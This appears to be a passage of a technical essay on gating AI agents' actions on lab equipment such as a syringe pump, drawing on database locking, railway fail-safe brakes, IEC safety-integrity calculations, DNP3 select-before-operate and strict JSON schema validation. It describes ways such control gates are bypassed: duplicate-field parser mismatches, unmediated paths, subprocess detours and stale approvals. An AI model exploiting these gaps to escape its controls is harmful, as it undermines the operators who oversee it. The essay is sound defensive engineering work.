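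Fernandez adds the "escalate" outcome and the application to permission systems. The theorem is close to a definition. It assumes outside events that the gate can't prevent, delay or reorder, so the counterexample can't occur if nothing else can touch vessel 7. If the designer prevents the counterexample with a lock, Fernandez counts the locked system as atomic, so no remedy could contradict the theorem.

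The written assumptions also leave a small gap. One requires that some action be permissible in some state, and another requires that some outside event lead to a state where some action is forbidden, but the two actions need not be the same. A laboratory with one action that is always allowed and another that is always forbidden would satisfy both assumptions, and a split gate would work perfectly there. The proof needs an event that turns a permissible action into a forbidden one, as the pour does. The gap is easy to repair, and such slips are to be expected in a single-author preprint.

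The paper's survey of existing systems deserves more caution. Fernandez rates only the paper's own protocol as fully atomic, and rates Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates permission rules for other software, as split. But Open Policy Agent was never meant to carry out the action. A database transaction that encloses both the check and the change is also atomic by Fernandez's own account, and programmers have used such transactions for decades.

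### Conditional writes, locks and short approvals

The usual remedy in a database is a conditional write. The record for vessel 7 carries a version number that goes up with every change. The gate sends "add 50 ml if the record is still at version 12", and the database compares the number and makes the change in one step. If the chemist has recorded the pour in the meantime, the record is at version 13 and the write fails. Alternatively, the gate can lock the record before it checks and release the lock after the change, but other programs have to wait until the lock is released.

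*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* reports an experiment on how much the gate has to re-check. A separate program changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after they were approved, which made 4,403 of them invalid. A gate that re-checked nothing let all 4,403 through. Re-checking only the action's content let through 61% of the invalid actions, and re-checking only the state and the authority let through 39%. Re-checking everything together let none through and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. On an outside set of 2,560 attacks, however, the same gate let 25% of invalid effects through, because many of those attacks changed facts that it did not check.

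A version number has the same weakness. If the chemist withdraws permission for the 50 ml but doesn't touch the vessel, the record is still at version 12 and the conditional write succeeds. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the service that makes the change to find at least one complete and current justification for the exact action. The service can't combine parts of different justifications. Suppose one approval, still in force, was given when the vessel was empty, and another was given for its present contents but has since been withdrawn. If a gate checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the present contents, both checks pass, although nobody currently approves of adding reagent to what is in the vessel. Santos-Grueiro's monitor added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50, so delay is a poor reason to skip the re-check.

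These methods are harder to use when one machine holds the approvals and another controls the pump, because no single lock covers both. The approval service can instead issue a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action that expires after, say, 30 seconds. The pump's controller uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. If the chemist withdraws approval after 5 seconds, the reservation remains valid for another 25, plus any difference between the two machines' clocks. Expiry limits how out of date an approval can be, but a shorter limit makes more legitimate requests arrive too late.

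An expired reservation also doesn't show that nothing happened, since a late request can overspend a budget just as it can fill a vessel twice. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, therefore oppose giving one agent's share of a budget to another after a timeout. They would keep the share reserved until reliable evidence shows what happened, or write it off permanently.

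### The vessel has no version number

All of these methods protect records. A lock on the record for vessel 7 stops other programs from changing it, but the chemist can still pour, a valve can leak and a reaction can foam. The version number goes up only when somebody writes to the database, so checking it doesn't detect physical changes that nobody has recorded.

The pump's stroke also takes time. A database can compare and write in a few milliseconds, while pumping 50 ml at 5 ml per second takes 10 seconds. Unlike Fernandez's F, the stroke isn't a single step, so a check at the start can't detect changes that happen during it. A float switch that cuts the motor when the vessel is nearly full keeps checking throughout the stroke. This prevents a spill, but sometimes stops the pump at 20 ml, which is a partial effect.

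The other option is to leave a margin. If the open inlet can add at most 2 ml per second, and the check and the stroke together take at most 12 seconds, up to 24 ml may arrive in the meantime. The gate should then permit 50 ml only if the vessel has room for 74 ml. Like waiting out a request's time in transit, this works only if the limits it relies on are known rather than guessed.

### Closing the other routes

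In Fernandez's terms, the chemist's pour was an outside event only because no gate governed it. Using the pump's front buttons, the serial cable or a second pump with a tube into the same vessel would be an outside event for the same reason. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but a designer still has to work out what counts as an access to vessel 7.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state the condition formally for SpecHarness, a harness that holds agents to written specifications. An action a, such as adding 50 ml to vessel 7, is closed if and only if, for every available path π that can produce an equivalent effect, the system either puts π through the same authorisation as a or denies it altogether. The laboratory could meet this condition by routing the serial cable through the gate and disabling the front buttons.

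Li and colleagues tested their own system with 1,628 cases, including malformed requests, expired permits and detours through other programs, and found 11 violations. Four involved subprocesses (programs started by another program). None occurred when the agent used the direct route, so testing only that route would have missed them all. They then excluded the routes with violations from their guarantee. Only 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements in one benchmark (44%) qualified for blocking in advance. For the others, SpecHarness checks the result afterwards and withholds acceptance if it is wrong. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a file in an isolated workspace, which the agent can rewrite, but it is too late for a reagent that has already been added to a vessel.

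The condition also depends on two human judgements. Someone has to list the available paths, and no test will catch one that is left out, such as a forgotten cable. Someone also has to decide which effects are equivalent. If the rules forbid a single 50 ml dose, for example, whether ten 5 ml doses are equivalent to it depends on the chemistry.

### What a refusal leaves behind

"The state is unchanged" means that nothing in s has changed, and s contains only what the modeller put there. A real refusal always uses some time, during which the reagent ages and other requests may wait. It usually leaves a log entry, and it can leave several other traces:

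- **Locks.** A gate that locks the record for vessel 7, refuses the request and then crashes may leave the record locked.
- **Counters.** If the agent may dispense 20 times a day and the gate counts requests on arrival, 20 refusals use up the day's allowance. A single-use approval can disappear in the same way.
- **Information.** An agent that requests 60, 70 and 80 ml and notes where the refusals begin has measured the free space in the vessel. An error message saying that batch 112 belongs to another group confirms that batch 112 exists.

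The check itself can change something. Dean and Hu warn that opening a file on some devices has a side effect, such as rewinding a tape.

The order of the checks determines how much of this builds up. Santos-Grueiro's monitor first verifies the form of the request's justification, then authenticates it, then looks up the current state, then compares the request with what was approved, and leaves the final re-check to the service that acts. For the pump, a similar order would be:

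1. Check the form of the message, including its units, which requires no information from anywhere else.
2. Verify who sent it.
3. Check whether this sender may use this vessel, before reading anything about the vessel, so that a stranger learns nothing about its contents.
4. Read the level, the syringe and the batch without reserving any of them.
5. Lock the record, re-check whatever may have changed, count the request against the allowance, use up the approval and commit, all in one transaction.

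Most refusals then happen in the first four steps, before the gate has locked or used up anything. If step 5 fails or a crash interrupts it, the database undoes the whole transaction, including the count and the use of the approval.

Some traces of a refusal are worth keeping. A limit on wrong passwords has to count refusals, or an attacker could keep guessing forever. A vague error message protects the other group's batch but leaves an honest agent unsure what to fix. The gate can give the sender the same short answer whether a batch doesn't exist or belongs to another group, and record the real reason for the staff.

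### Event sourcing and Ethereum

Two widely used designs treat these traces in opposite ways. An event-sourced system stores a list of everything that has happened, such as "50 ml dispensed into vessel 7", and computes the current state by replaying the list. Requests, which programmers call commands, do not go on the list. The program that handles a command computes the current state, checks the command, and either appends an event or rejects the command and appends nothing. Replaying the list after a rejection gives the same state as before, which is Fernandez's (refuse, s). To close the gap between check and use, the program uses a conditional write again, appending its event only if the list hasn't grown since the program read it.

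Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of independently run computers keep in agreement. Its transactions can run small programs called contracts. A contract can check a balance and move the money within one transaction, and no other transaction can run between the two steps. If the balance is too low, the contract reverts, and the computers discard every change it made. But the sender still pays a fee for the computation up to that point.

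The fee exists because, in general, a transaction that will revert can be detected only by running it, and every computer that verifies the ledger repeats the work. If failed transactions were free, anyone could keep the network busy with programs written to fail at their last instruction. The fee also stops programs that would otherwise run forever, because the computation ends when the fee reaches a maximum that the sender set in advance. A transaction with an invalid signature never enters the ledger and costs its sender nothing, because a computer can reject it after one quick check. The operator of an event-sourced system also spends computing time on rejected commands, but usually knows who is sending them and can cut off abusive senders.

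A reverted Ethereum transaction also uses up the sender's current serial number, so the same signed transaction can never run later. A plain event-sourced system does not record rejections, which can be dangerous when it controls a pump. Suppose an agent sends a request twice because the first reply was slow. The first copy arrives when vessel 7 is full, and the gate refuses it, so the agent uses vessel 8 instead. A chemist then empties vessel 7. When the delayed second copy arrives, the gate permits it, and both vessels end up containing 50 ml.

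An idempotency key prevents this only if the gate stores refusals under the key as well as successes. The second copy then gets the original refusal, and an agent making a new attempt has to send a new key. The gate therefore has to change its own records for a refusal to apply to later copies. It should store the key only after verifying the sender, so that strangers can't fill up the table.

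## Reliability calculations and standards from industrial control

A gate can record a refusal only while it is running, so when the power fails or somebody cuts a cable, the equipment has to reach a safe condition without a program to direct it. Railway engineers solved a version of this problem in the nineteenth century with the automatic brake. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If a hose comes apart, the air escapes and the brakes come on in both halves of the train. In another version, a vacuum holds the brakes off, and air leaking in applies them.

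Some trains of the 1880s had a simpler vacuum brake, which the driver applied by creating a vacuum. If the pipe came apart, the vehicles behind that point had only hand brakes.

### The Armagh accident

On 12 June 1889, an excursion train with the simpler brake stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, about 190 metres from the top. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* reproduces the government inspector's report. The official in charge had the crew uncouple the last ten of the fifteen vehicles so that the engine could take the front five ahead. This also disconnected the brake pipe, so only one hand brake and some stones behind the wheels held the ten vehicles. When the driver tried to start, the front part rolled back a little and bumped them. The ten vehicles ran a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next train, killing 80 people.

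The inspector repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train, and the hand brake held the ten vehicles through the same bump. He concluded that the guard hadn't applied it fully or that a passenger had turned the handle. So the brake was strong enough, but it depended on somebody using it correctly. The inspector wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. That is a judgement about a single accident, but it is convincing because the crew had parted the pipe, which would have applied an automatic brake.

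Six days later, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a member asked the government about the many hundreds of accident reports since 1877 in which inspectors had recommended automatic brakes. Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act that August. The Act enforced the use of continuous automatic brakes, which work along the whole train, according to The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster*.

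One drawback of the automatic brake is that a burst hose stops an otherwise sound train, perhaps in the path of another. According to Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*, the Act also let the government require the block system, which keeps a second train out of a section of line until the first has left. The brake's stored energy can also leak over several hours, so a parked train still needs hand brakes.

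### De-energise to trip

Engineers call the general method de-energise-to-trip, where a trip is the action that puts equipment into its safe state. A relay, valve or brake needs power to stay in its running position, and a spring or gravity moves it to its safe position when the power is lost. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a failed controller therefore has the same effect as a deliberate stop.

For the syringe pump, the gate could hold a relay closed while the plunger moves. If the gate loses power, the relay opens and the motor stops. A frozen program might leave its output switched on, so the relay also needs a watchdog, a timer that opens the relay unless the program resets the timer every fraction of a second. Neither measure helps if the relay's contacts have welded together, because de-energise-to-trip protects against loss of power or signal but not against a part stuck in its running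 position.

Some safety systems need power to act, because a false trip would do harm. Systems that flood a computer room with fire-suppressing gas usually work this way. A broken wire would disable the protection without anyone noticing, so designers monitor the wiring and add a backup power supply.

### Choosing the safe state

Suppose a vessel holds a mixture that heats up as it reacts. If the power fails, a spring should close the reagent inlet. Another spring should open the cooling-water valve, because losing the cooling could make the reaction run away. Closing every valve on failure would protect the vessel from overfilling but let it overheat.

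Some safe states take power to maintain. If a mixture is dangerous when it settles, the stirrer needs a backup power supply, because a spring can't keep it turning. The right response can also change during a batch. Stopping everything may be harmless before the chemist adds the second reagent but dangerous ten minutes afterwards.

The vessel also needs cooling when the gate correctly refuses an agent's command to open the cooling valve. A temperature switch should therefore be able to open the valve without going through the gate.

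### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes three ways of stopping. Its sixth edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2021. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to robots:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts the power at once | Off |
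| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, but friction, gravity and the brakes determine where the machine stops. A robot arm carrying an open beaker might spill it. Category 1 would stop the arm more gently, but only if the motors and their controller still work. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, gives category 1 as the default. The controller uses the motors to stop the robot and cuts their power after about a second, which limits how long a faulty controlled stop can last.

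Category 2 holds the arm in position under power. This suits a short pause, but the machine could still move, so an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

None of the three categories completes the interrupted action. If the syringe pump stops at 20 ml, somebody still has to decide what to do about the partial effect.

### How often the protection fails

Engineers can calculate the trade-off involved in adding more sensors or requiring them to agree. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process plants such as refineries. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) still uses the formulas from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. The second edition of IEC 61511 was published in 2016 and amended in 2017.

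The main quantity is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the protection doesn't act when it should. Suppose a float switch should stop the pump when vessel 7 is too full. Dangerous undetected faults, which disable the switch without any sign, occur at a rate λ of one per million hours. A technician tests the switch every T = 8,760 hours, or once a year, and repairs any fault.

At time t after a test, the chance that the switch has a hidden fault is about λt. This rises steadily from zero to λT, or 0.00876, so its average over the year is half that, about 0.0044. If the vessel overfills at a random moment, the switch fails to stop the pump about once in 228 times.

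In one-of-two voting, either of two switches can stop the pump, so the protection fails only if both are faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that both switches are faulty at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. In two-of-three voting, the pump stops when at least two of three switches signal a high level. The protection fails if any two are faulty, and there are three such pairs, so the average is three times as large, or (λT)².

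Faults are often not independent. A technician may calibrate all the switches wrongly, or the same residue may jam every float. In the usual model, a share β of the faults has a common cause and disables all the switches together. Adding switches of the same kind does not protect against those faults.

A second switch also adds another way to stop the pump by mistake. Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips, although neither standard gives a formula for it. Ye's derivation starts from two shutdown valves in one pipe. Either valve can stop the flow, whether it closes in an emergency or by mistake. Likewise, if a function acts when M of its N sensors signal danger, M simultaneous false signals will trip it.

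In Ye's formulas for common arrangements below, s is the rate at which one switch gives a false signal, and R is the average time to repair it.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | False-trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | λT/2 | s |
| One of two | (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 2s |
| Two of three | (1 − β)²(λT)² + βλT/2 | 6(1 − β)²s²R + βs |

To estimate the false trips, suppose each switch also gives one false signal per million hours, a repair takes 24 hours, and a plant has 200 such functions. The last column includes a 5% common-cause share.

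| Voting | Fails on demand, independent faults | Fails on demand, 5% common cause | False trips in the plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | 1.8 |
| One of two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 4,100 | 3.5 |
| Two of three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 0.09 |

A second switch would make the protection 171 times more reliable if failures had no common causes, but with common causes the improvement is 18 times. Common causes then account for about 90% of the remaining failures under one-of-two voting and 76% under two-of-three. Adding a third switch that could also stop the pump on its own would hardly help, because at β = 5% any number of identical switches can be at most 20 times more reliable than one.

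The difference is enough to change the protection's classification under IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one before. One failure in 39,000 demands would fall in the range for level 4, the highest, while one in 4,100 falls in the range for level 3. A complete protective function also includes the logic and the valve or relay that stops the flow. A single relay with the same fault rate as one switch would bring the whole function back to about one failure in 220 demands, wasting most of the money spent on the second switch.

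Two-of-three voting needs one more switch than one-of-two and is slightly less reliable on demand, but it causes about a fortieth as many false trips. Fewer false trips help safety as well as production. Ye warns that frequent false trips lead operators to distrust the protection and bypass it, and that each restart is another chance for human error.

Failing closed can also raise the false-trip rate. If a switch can detect its own fault, the designer may have the pump stop whenever the switch reports one. Ye then counts these detected faults, along with false signals, as causes of false trips. Similarly, a gate that refuses whenever its permission server reports an error gives more protection but can refuse actions that should be allowed. For the pump, the alternative is to keep it running while the fault is repaired. The vessel is then less protected for a day, compared with the half-year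 that a hidden fault lasts on average.

### What the calculation leaves out

The common-cause share, β, dominates the result, but often nobody has measured it for the plant. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, covers several ways to set it, including one in IEC 61508. Raising β from 2% to 10% makes the one-of-two arrangement about four times less reliable. Engineers also disagree about how to apply β. Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting, which gives one failure in about 1,900 demands instead of one in 3,500.

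Software and specification errors are a larger omission. Engineers can estimate how fast a float wears out from many similar floats, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the input that triggers it arrives. Running two copies of the same permission program protects against a computer failure but not against a wrong rule. Both copies give the same wrong answer, so β is effectively 100% for such an error.

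A specification can be wrong even when every part works. If an engineer sets the high-level alarm at 80 ml for a vessel that overflows at 60 ml, all three switches will correctly indicate that the level is below the limit while the reagent runs onto the bench. IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly through requirements on how people specify, write, review and test a system, rather than by adding a failure rate to the formula. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook, 2010 Edition* (2010) presents a method that includes software and human failures in the total, but the result is only as accurate as the data on those failures.

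So the "one in 4,100" figure applies to worn and broken switches in a plant where the design is right and the yearly test finds every fault. It is a poor guide to the risk from a bug in a gate, and a worse guide to the risk from an attacker, who can wait until a switch fails or make it fail.

### Select before operate

Power companies have another protection, which checks a command before it can move anything. DNP3 is a protocol that, according to *Design and Evaluation of A Cyber-Physical Resilient Power System Testbed* (2020), North American electric utilities use extensively. A control centre, called the master, sends commands to a remote device, called the outstation. For an important command, such as opening a circuit breaker, it can use select-before-operate, which Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations* describes from the master's side:

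1. **Select.** The master sends the full command, such as "open breaker 12", marked as a selection.
2. **Check and reserve.** The outstation checks that breaker 12 exists, supports the command and is not already busy. It then reserves the breaker and starts a timer, but moves nothing.
3. **Echo.** The outstation sends the command back, and the master compares it with the original.
4. **Operate.** If the two match, the master sends the same command again, marked for execution. The outstation acts only if this matches the selection and arrives before the timer runs out.
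5. **Confirmation.** The outstation reports that it has accepted the command, and the master can then read the breaker's position to see whether it moved.

Elipse Software lists separate refusal codes that the outstation can return for an operate command that arrives too late, an operate command that arrives without a selection, a badly formed message, an unsupported operation and a hardware fault. A master can therefore tell a late command from a broken device, which it couldn't do from a timeout alone.

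The echo catches a command that changed on the way, for example if an error turned breaker 12 into breaker 13. But if an agent meant to open breaker 12 and asked for breaker 13, the echo will match the request and won't reveal the mistake.

The select timer guards against late commits, because an old operate command has no effect once the selection has expired. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, calculated that an attacker on the network could in theory delay a control signal to equipment such as a heat pump by roughly 48 hours in some configurations, and the equipment would still obey it. ManualsLib's *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings* lists a select timer of 10 seconds for one protective relay. The timer needs only the outstation's clock, whereas discarding commands by their send time requires two clocks to agree. The outstation's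 timer is already running when the master receives the echo and sends the operate command, so if the confirmation gets lost, the master can wait 10 seconds, plus the time the breaker takes to move, and then read the breaker's position. If the breaker is still closed, that command can no longer open it.

A second copy of the operate command has no effect either, because the first one used up the selection. But if the master repeats the whole sequence, it creates a new selection and the command runs again. Repeating "open breaker 12" is harmless because the breaker is already open, but repeating "raise the voltage by one step" raises the voltage one step too far.

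Reserving a device also delays other communication with it. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that DNP3 requires the operate command to be the next request after the selection, so the control software stops reading from that unit while it waits. Each unit can handle only one select-and-operate sequence at a time. A selection holds up other work, as a yes vote does in two-phase commit, but it expires by itself if the master disappears.

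IEC 61850, a standard for communication in electrical substations, offers the same method with stronger reporting. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, a client using "normal security" isn't told whether the operation succeeded. With "enhanced security", the device supervises the result and reports the details of a failure. "Security" here means supervising the outcome, not protecting against intruders. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* adds that only the client that selected a device can operate it, and that every sequence must end with a termination message. An agent that controls equipment should use the enhanced version wherever it can, because a device may accept a command and then fail to complete it.

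### When one pole sticks

Selection can't guarantee that a command takes full effect. A high-voltage line, for example, carries three alternating currents, called phases, and a large circuit breaker interrupts each with a separate pole. In many such breakers, each pole has its own mechanism. When the master orders a closed breaker to open, the selection can succeed, the echo can match and the operate command can arrive in time, but two poles may open while the third sticks closed.

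Selecting the breaker showed only that the outstation would accept the command, so the mechanism could still fail to move. The result is a partial effect, in which one pole is stuck and its phase stays connected while the other two are cut off. Unbalanced currents can overheat generators and motors, so the breaker can't stay like this until an engineer arrives. Enhanced security would report the failure but wouldn't correct it.

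Pole-discrepancy protection compares the positions of a circuit breaker's three poles and opens all three if their positions differ for longer than a set delay. The delay is necessary because the poles never move at exactly the same moment, and because some lines are set up to open one pole briefly to clear a fault.

If the master was closing the breaker and one pole stayed open, the protection opens the other two, which undoes the command. If the master was opening the breaker and one pole stayed closed, the protection repeats the order, which completes the command if the stuck pole now moves. In both cases the protection is designed to open the whole breaker, because open is its safe state. If the pole still doesn't move, a further protection opens the neighbouring breakers, which isolates the stuck one but also cuts off whatever else they supply.

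A designer could give vessel 7 a similar rule. If a transfer stops partway, the controller closes the inlet, keeps the stirrer and cooling running, and alerts a chemist, whether the request was to fill the vessel or to empty it. The rule only has to specify a condition that is safe to wait in, so the controller doesn't need a procedure for undoing a transfer of 20 ml.

### AI in control systems

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set performance and safety thresholds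 for doing so. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

To revert, a conventional temperature controller has to take over, because refusing the agent's commands would only leave the cooling valve for vessel 7 at its last setting. The designer has to decide what triggers the change. CISA leaves the choice of safe state to each sector. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, so manual control may be a weaker fallback after several years in which the AI rarely failed.

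The guidance gives no failure rate for an AI system, and the formulas above can't supply one, because an agent's mistakes depend more on its inputs than on its age. A plant doesn't need that rate for its protection system if it keeps the agent out of that system. The float switch then stops the pump whatever the agent requests, and the agent can't change the switch's setting or bypass it.

Even then, the agent affects how often the plant needs the switch. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, recommend using the average probability of failure on demand for protection that is needed less than once a year. If the old controller would have overfilled the vessel once every ten years, a single switch with the fault rate above would let a spill through about once in 2,300 years. If an agent tries to overfill it once a month, a hidden fault will usually cause a spill before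 the yearly test finds it, and spills will happen about once in 125 years. Spills become more frequent even though the switch is as reliable as before, so a plant that hands control to an agent should count how often its protection trips and redo the calculation with that number.

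## Studies of code and specifications: strict validation of requests

The float switch on vessel 7 reacts to a high level, whatever caused it. It can't detect that a request names the wrong batch, or that somebody meant 50 microlitres instead of 50 ml. The validator is the part of the gate that has to catch those errors, and every bad request it refuses is one less demand on the switch. Studies of source code show that working programs check a good deal less than specifications call for.

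### From message to command

Agents usually send requests as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The pump request might look like this, with the idempotency key at the end:

```json
{"vessel": 7, "batch": 112, "volume_ml": 50, "key": "7f3a"}
```

A validator can work through it in seven steps:

1. Refuse any message longer than, say, 2,000 bytes before parsing it, because a huge or deeply nested message can exhaust a parser's memory.
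2. Parse the text into values, and refuse anything that has two possible readings.
3. Rewrite the values in a canonical form, with one spelling for each value and a fixed order of fields, so that equivalent requests become identical text.
4. Compare the result with a closed schema, which rejects every field it doesn't list.
5. Check units and ranges. The field name fixes the unit here, and the syringe holds 60 ml, so 500 can't be right.
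6. Check the request against the current state. Batch 112 must be open, it must be in vessel 7, and the vessel must have room.
7. Bind the approval to these exact values, so that the pump can't receive any others.

The first five steps need only the message. The gate then checks who sent it and what the sender is allowed to do, before reading anything about the vessel.

### Two parsers, two doses

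JSON lets a sender write the same field twice:

```json
{"vessel": 7, "batch": 112, "volume_ml": 5, "volume_ml": 50, "key": "7f3a"}
```

Under the JSON standard, field names should be unique, but a repeated name isn't an error. Many parsers keep the last value, some keep the first, and others reject the message. If a request gives the dose first as 5 ml and then as 50 ml, and the gate's parser keeps the first value while the pump's parser keeps the last, the gate approves 5 ml and the pump delivers 50 ml. A schema check usually can't detect the repeated name, because it runs after the parser has discarded one of the values.

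Until 2017, the database Apache CouchDB used one parser to check the list of roles in a new user account and another to supply the list it later used to grant access. If an attacker wrote the list twice, once empty and once with the administrator's role, the first parser read the empty list and the second read the one with the administrator's role.

Numbers can also change when one program sends them to another. Many parsers store every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2<sup>53</sup>, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. A laboratory with 16-digit batch numbers could approve a dose for one batch and record it against another. Sending long identifiers as text avoids this. Such parsers also can't store fractions like 0.1 exactly. These errors are smaller, and a gate can avoid them by counting whole microlitres.

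A system can also create a second copy of a value on purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server have an argument copied into the header of a web request, so that machines along the route can read it without parsing the body. If the copies differ, two programs could act on different values. The protocol restricts these headers to text, true-or-false values and whole numbers in the range that can be represented exactly, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists an error code named HeaderMismatch.

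A gate can avoid most of these disagreements by parsing the request once, rejecting repeated fields, and sending the pump canonical text built from the checked values instead of the original request. The canonical text also uses a single format for numbers, which matters because JSON allows fifty to be written as 50, 50.0 or 5e1.

Converting a request to a canonical form can alter the request. *Faramesh*, the control layer between agents and tools, converts each proposed action to a canonical form before deciding on it. In the paper's worked example, three versions of an email request become the same text. Two differ only in the order of their fields, but the third has a space after the last word of the message and an extra empty field, and the conversion removes both. Losing the space is harmless in an email but could matter in a password or a file name, so a canonical form should reorder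 fields and standardize how numbers are written but leave the contents of text fields unchanged.

### A closed schema for the pump

JSON Schema is a language for describing valid JSON. A short schema for the pump request, with a key shorter than a real one would be, is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "vessel": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12},
    "batch": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
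    "volume_ml": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 60},
    "key": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{4}$"}
  },
  "required": ["vessel", "batch", "volume_ml", "key"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It rejects all three of these requests:

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| `{"vessel": 7, "batch": 112, "volume": 50, "key": "7f3a"}` | `volume` has no unit and isn't on the list, and `volume_ml` is missing |
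| `{"vessel": 7, "batch": 112, "volume_ml": "50", "key": "7f3a"}` | The volume is text, not a number |
| `{"vessel": 7, "batch": 112, "volume_ml": 50, "key": "7f3a", "dry_run": true}` | `dry_run` isn't on the list |

The third request is the most dangerous to let through. An agent would add `dry_run` to test the request without moving any liquid. JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the schema forbids them, so without the schema's last line, a typical gate would ignore `dry_run` and the pump would dispense 50 ml.

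Setting `"additionalProperties": false` at the top level of a JSON Schema rejects unlisted properties only in the outermost object, so each nested object needs its own setting. Many validators ignore keywords they don't recognise, so a programmer who types `additionalProperty` by mistake gets a schema that accepts unlisted properties, and no warning. For the same reason, a validator built for an older version of JSON Schema may ignore `unevaluatedProperties`, a newer keyword that can reject unlisted properties in a schema assembled from several parts.

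This has mattered more for MCP since July 2026, when the protocol began allowing tool schemas to use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, according to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026). Two of the protocol's rules make the schema checker fail closed. A program must return an error if it doesn't support the version a schema uses, and it should reject a schema that depends on an outside document it can't load instead of treating that schema as permissive.

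The schema accepts this request, which is wrong:

```json
{"vessel": 8, "batch": 112, "volume_ml": 50, "key": "7f3a"}
```

The chemist wanted the reagent in vessel 7, but the request names vessel 8. Every field has the right type and lies in the right range, so only a comparison with the laboratory's records can reveal the mistake. If batch 112 is only in vessel 7, the vessel and batch numbers conflict and the gate refuses the request. This is a good reason to require the batch number even though the pump doesn't need it. If the batch is split between vessels 7 and 8, the request passes every check, and only someone who knows the chemist's plan can catch the mistake.

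A schema can't check a value against the current date. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schema can require a date to be in the form dd/mm/yyyy but not to be in the future. The tool needs ordinary program code to check that.

### Approval for these exact values

Suppose a supervisor approves the request for vessel 7. The gate computes a hash of the canonical text, a short fingerprint that in practice no other text shares, and signs a permit containing the hash. Just before acting, the pump's controller hashes the command it received and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. This comparison is meant to catch failures like those in Santos-Grueiro's twelve advisories, in which an agent product ran something other than what the user had approved. It doesn't replace re-checking the vessel's state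 at execution, because the hash stays the same when the vessel fills up.

*Faramesh* issues permits of this kind. Its developers tested it on a single computer with their own executor. They report that all 10,000 direct calls without a permit failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new request. The decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, including 0.42 for the canonical form.

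Another of their numbers is harder to reconcile with this. The developers define coverage as the share of execution attempts in which no action ran without a valid permit, and they measured 0.9993 with no bypass attempts in progress. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts led to an action without a valid permit. The paper attributes the shortfall to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, so the developers may have also counted refused attempts against coverage. Either way, the tests don't yet show that the gate stops every action that lacks a valid permit.

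The same hash can also catch duplicates. *Faramesh* treats two requests with the same hash as one, and in a test with a million copies of a request spread over 64 simultaneous workers, the action never ran twice. But a chemist may want two separate 50 ml doses in the same vessel for the same batch, and those requests are identical unless each has its own idempotency key. If the canonical text includes that key, the gate can distinguish a second dose from a repeated message. Otherwise, it may suppress a dose the chemist wanted.

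### Refusing or repairing

If the gate receives the volume as text and converts it to a number, it may have to guess what the sender meant. The text "50" seems clear, but "1,500" means fifteen hundred in Britain and one and a half in Germany. Filling in a missing unit is the same kind of guess. Programmers often allow such conversions because they keep the system running and the intention seems obvious.

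Reordering the fields in a JSON request is harmless because their order has no meaning. A repair is risky when the request could mean more than one thing and the gate picks one meaning, because it then approves a request that nobody sent. If the gate can work out a likely correction, it should include the correction in the error message so that the agent can send it as a new request. The corrected version then reaches the agent, the log and any human approver. MCP supports this by having servers return input errors to the language model. Its earlier wording left some of those errors in a channel that did not reach the model.

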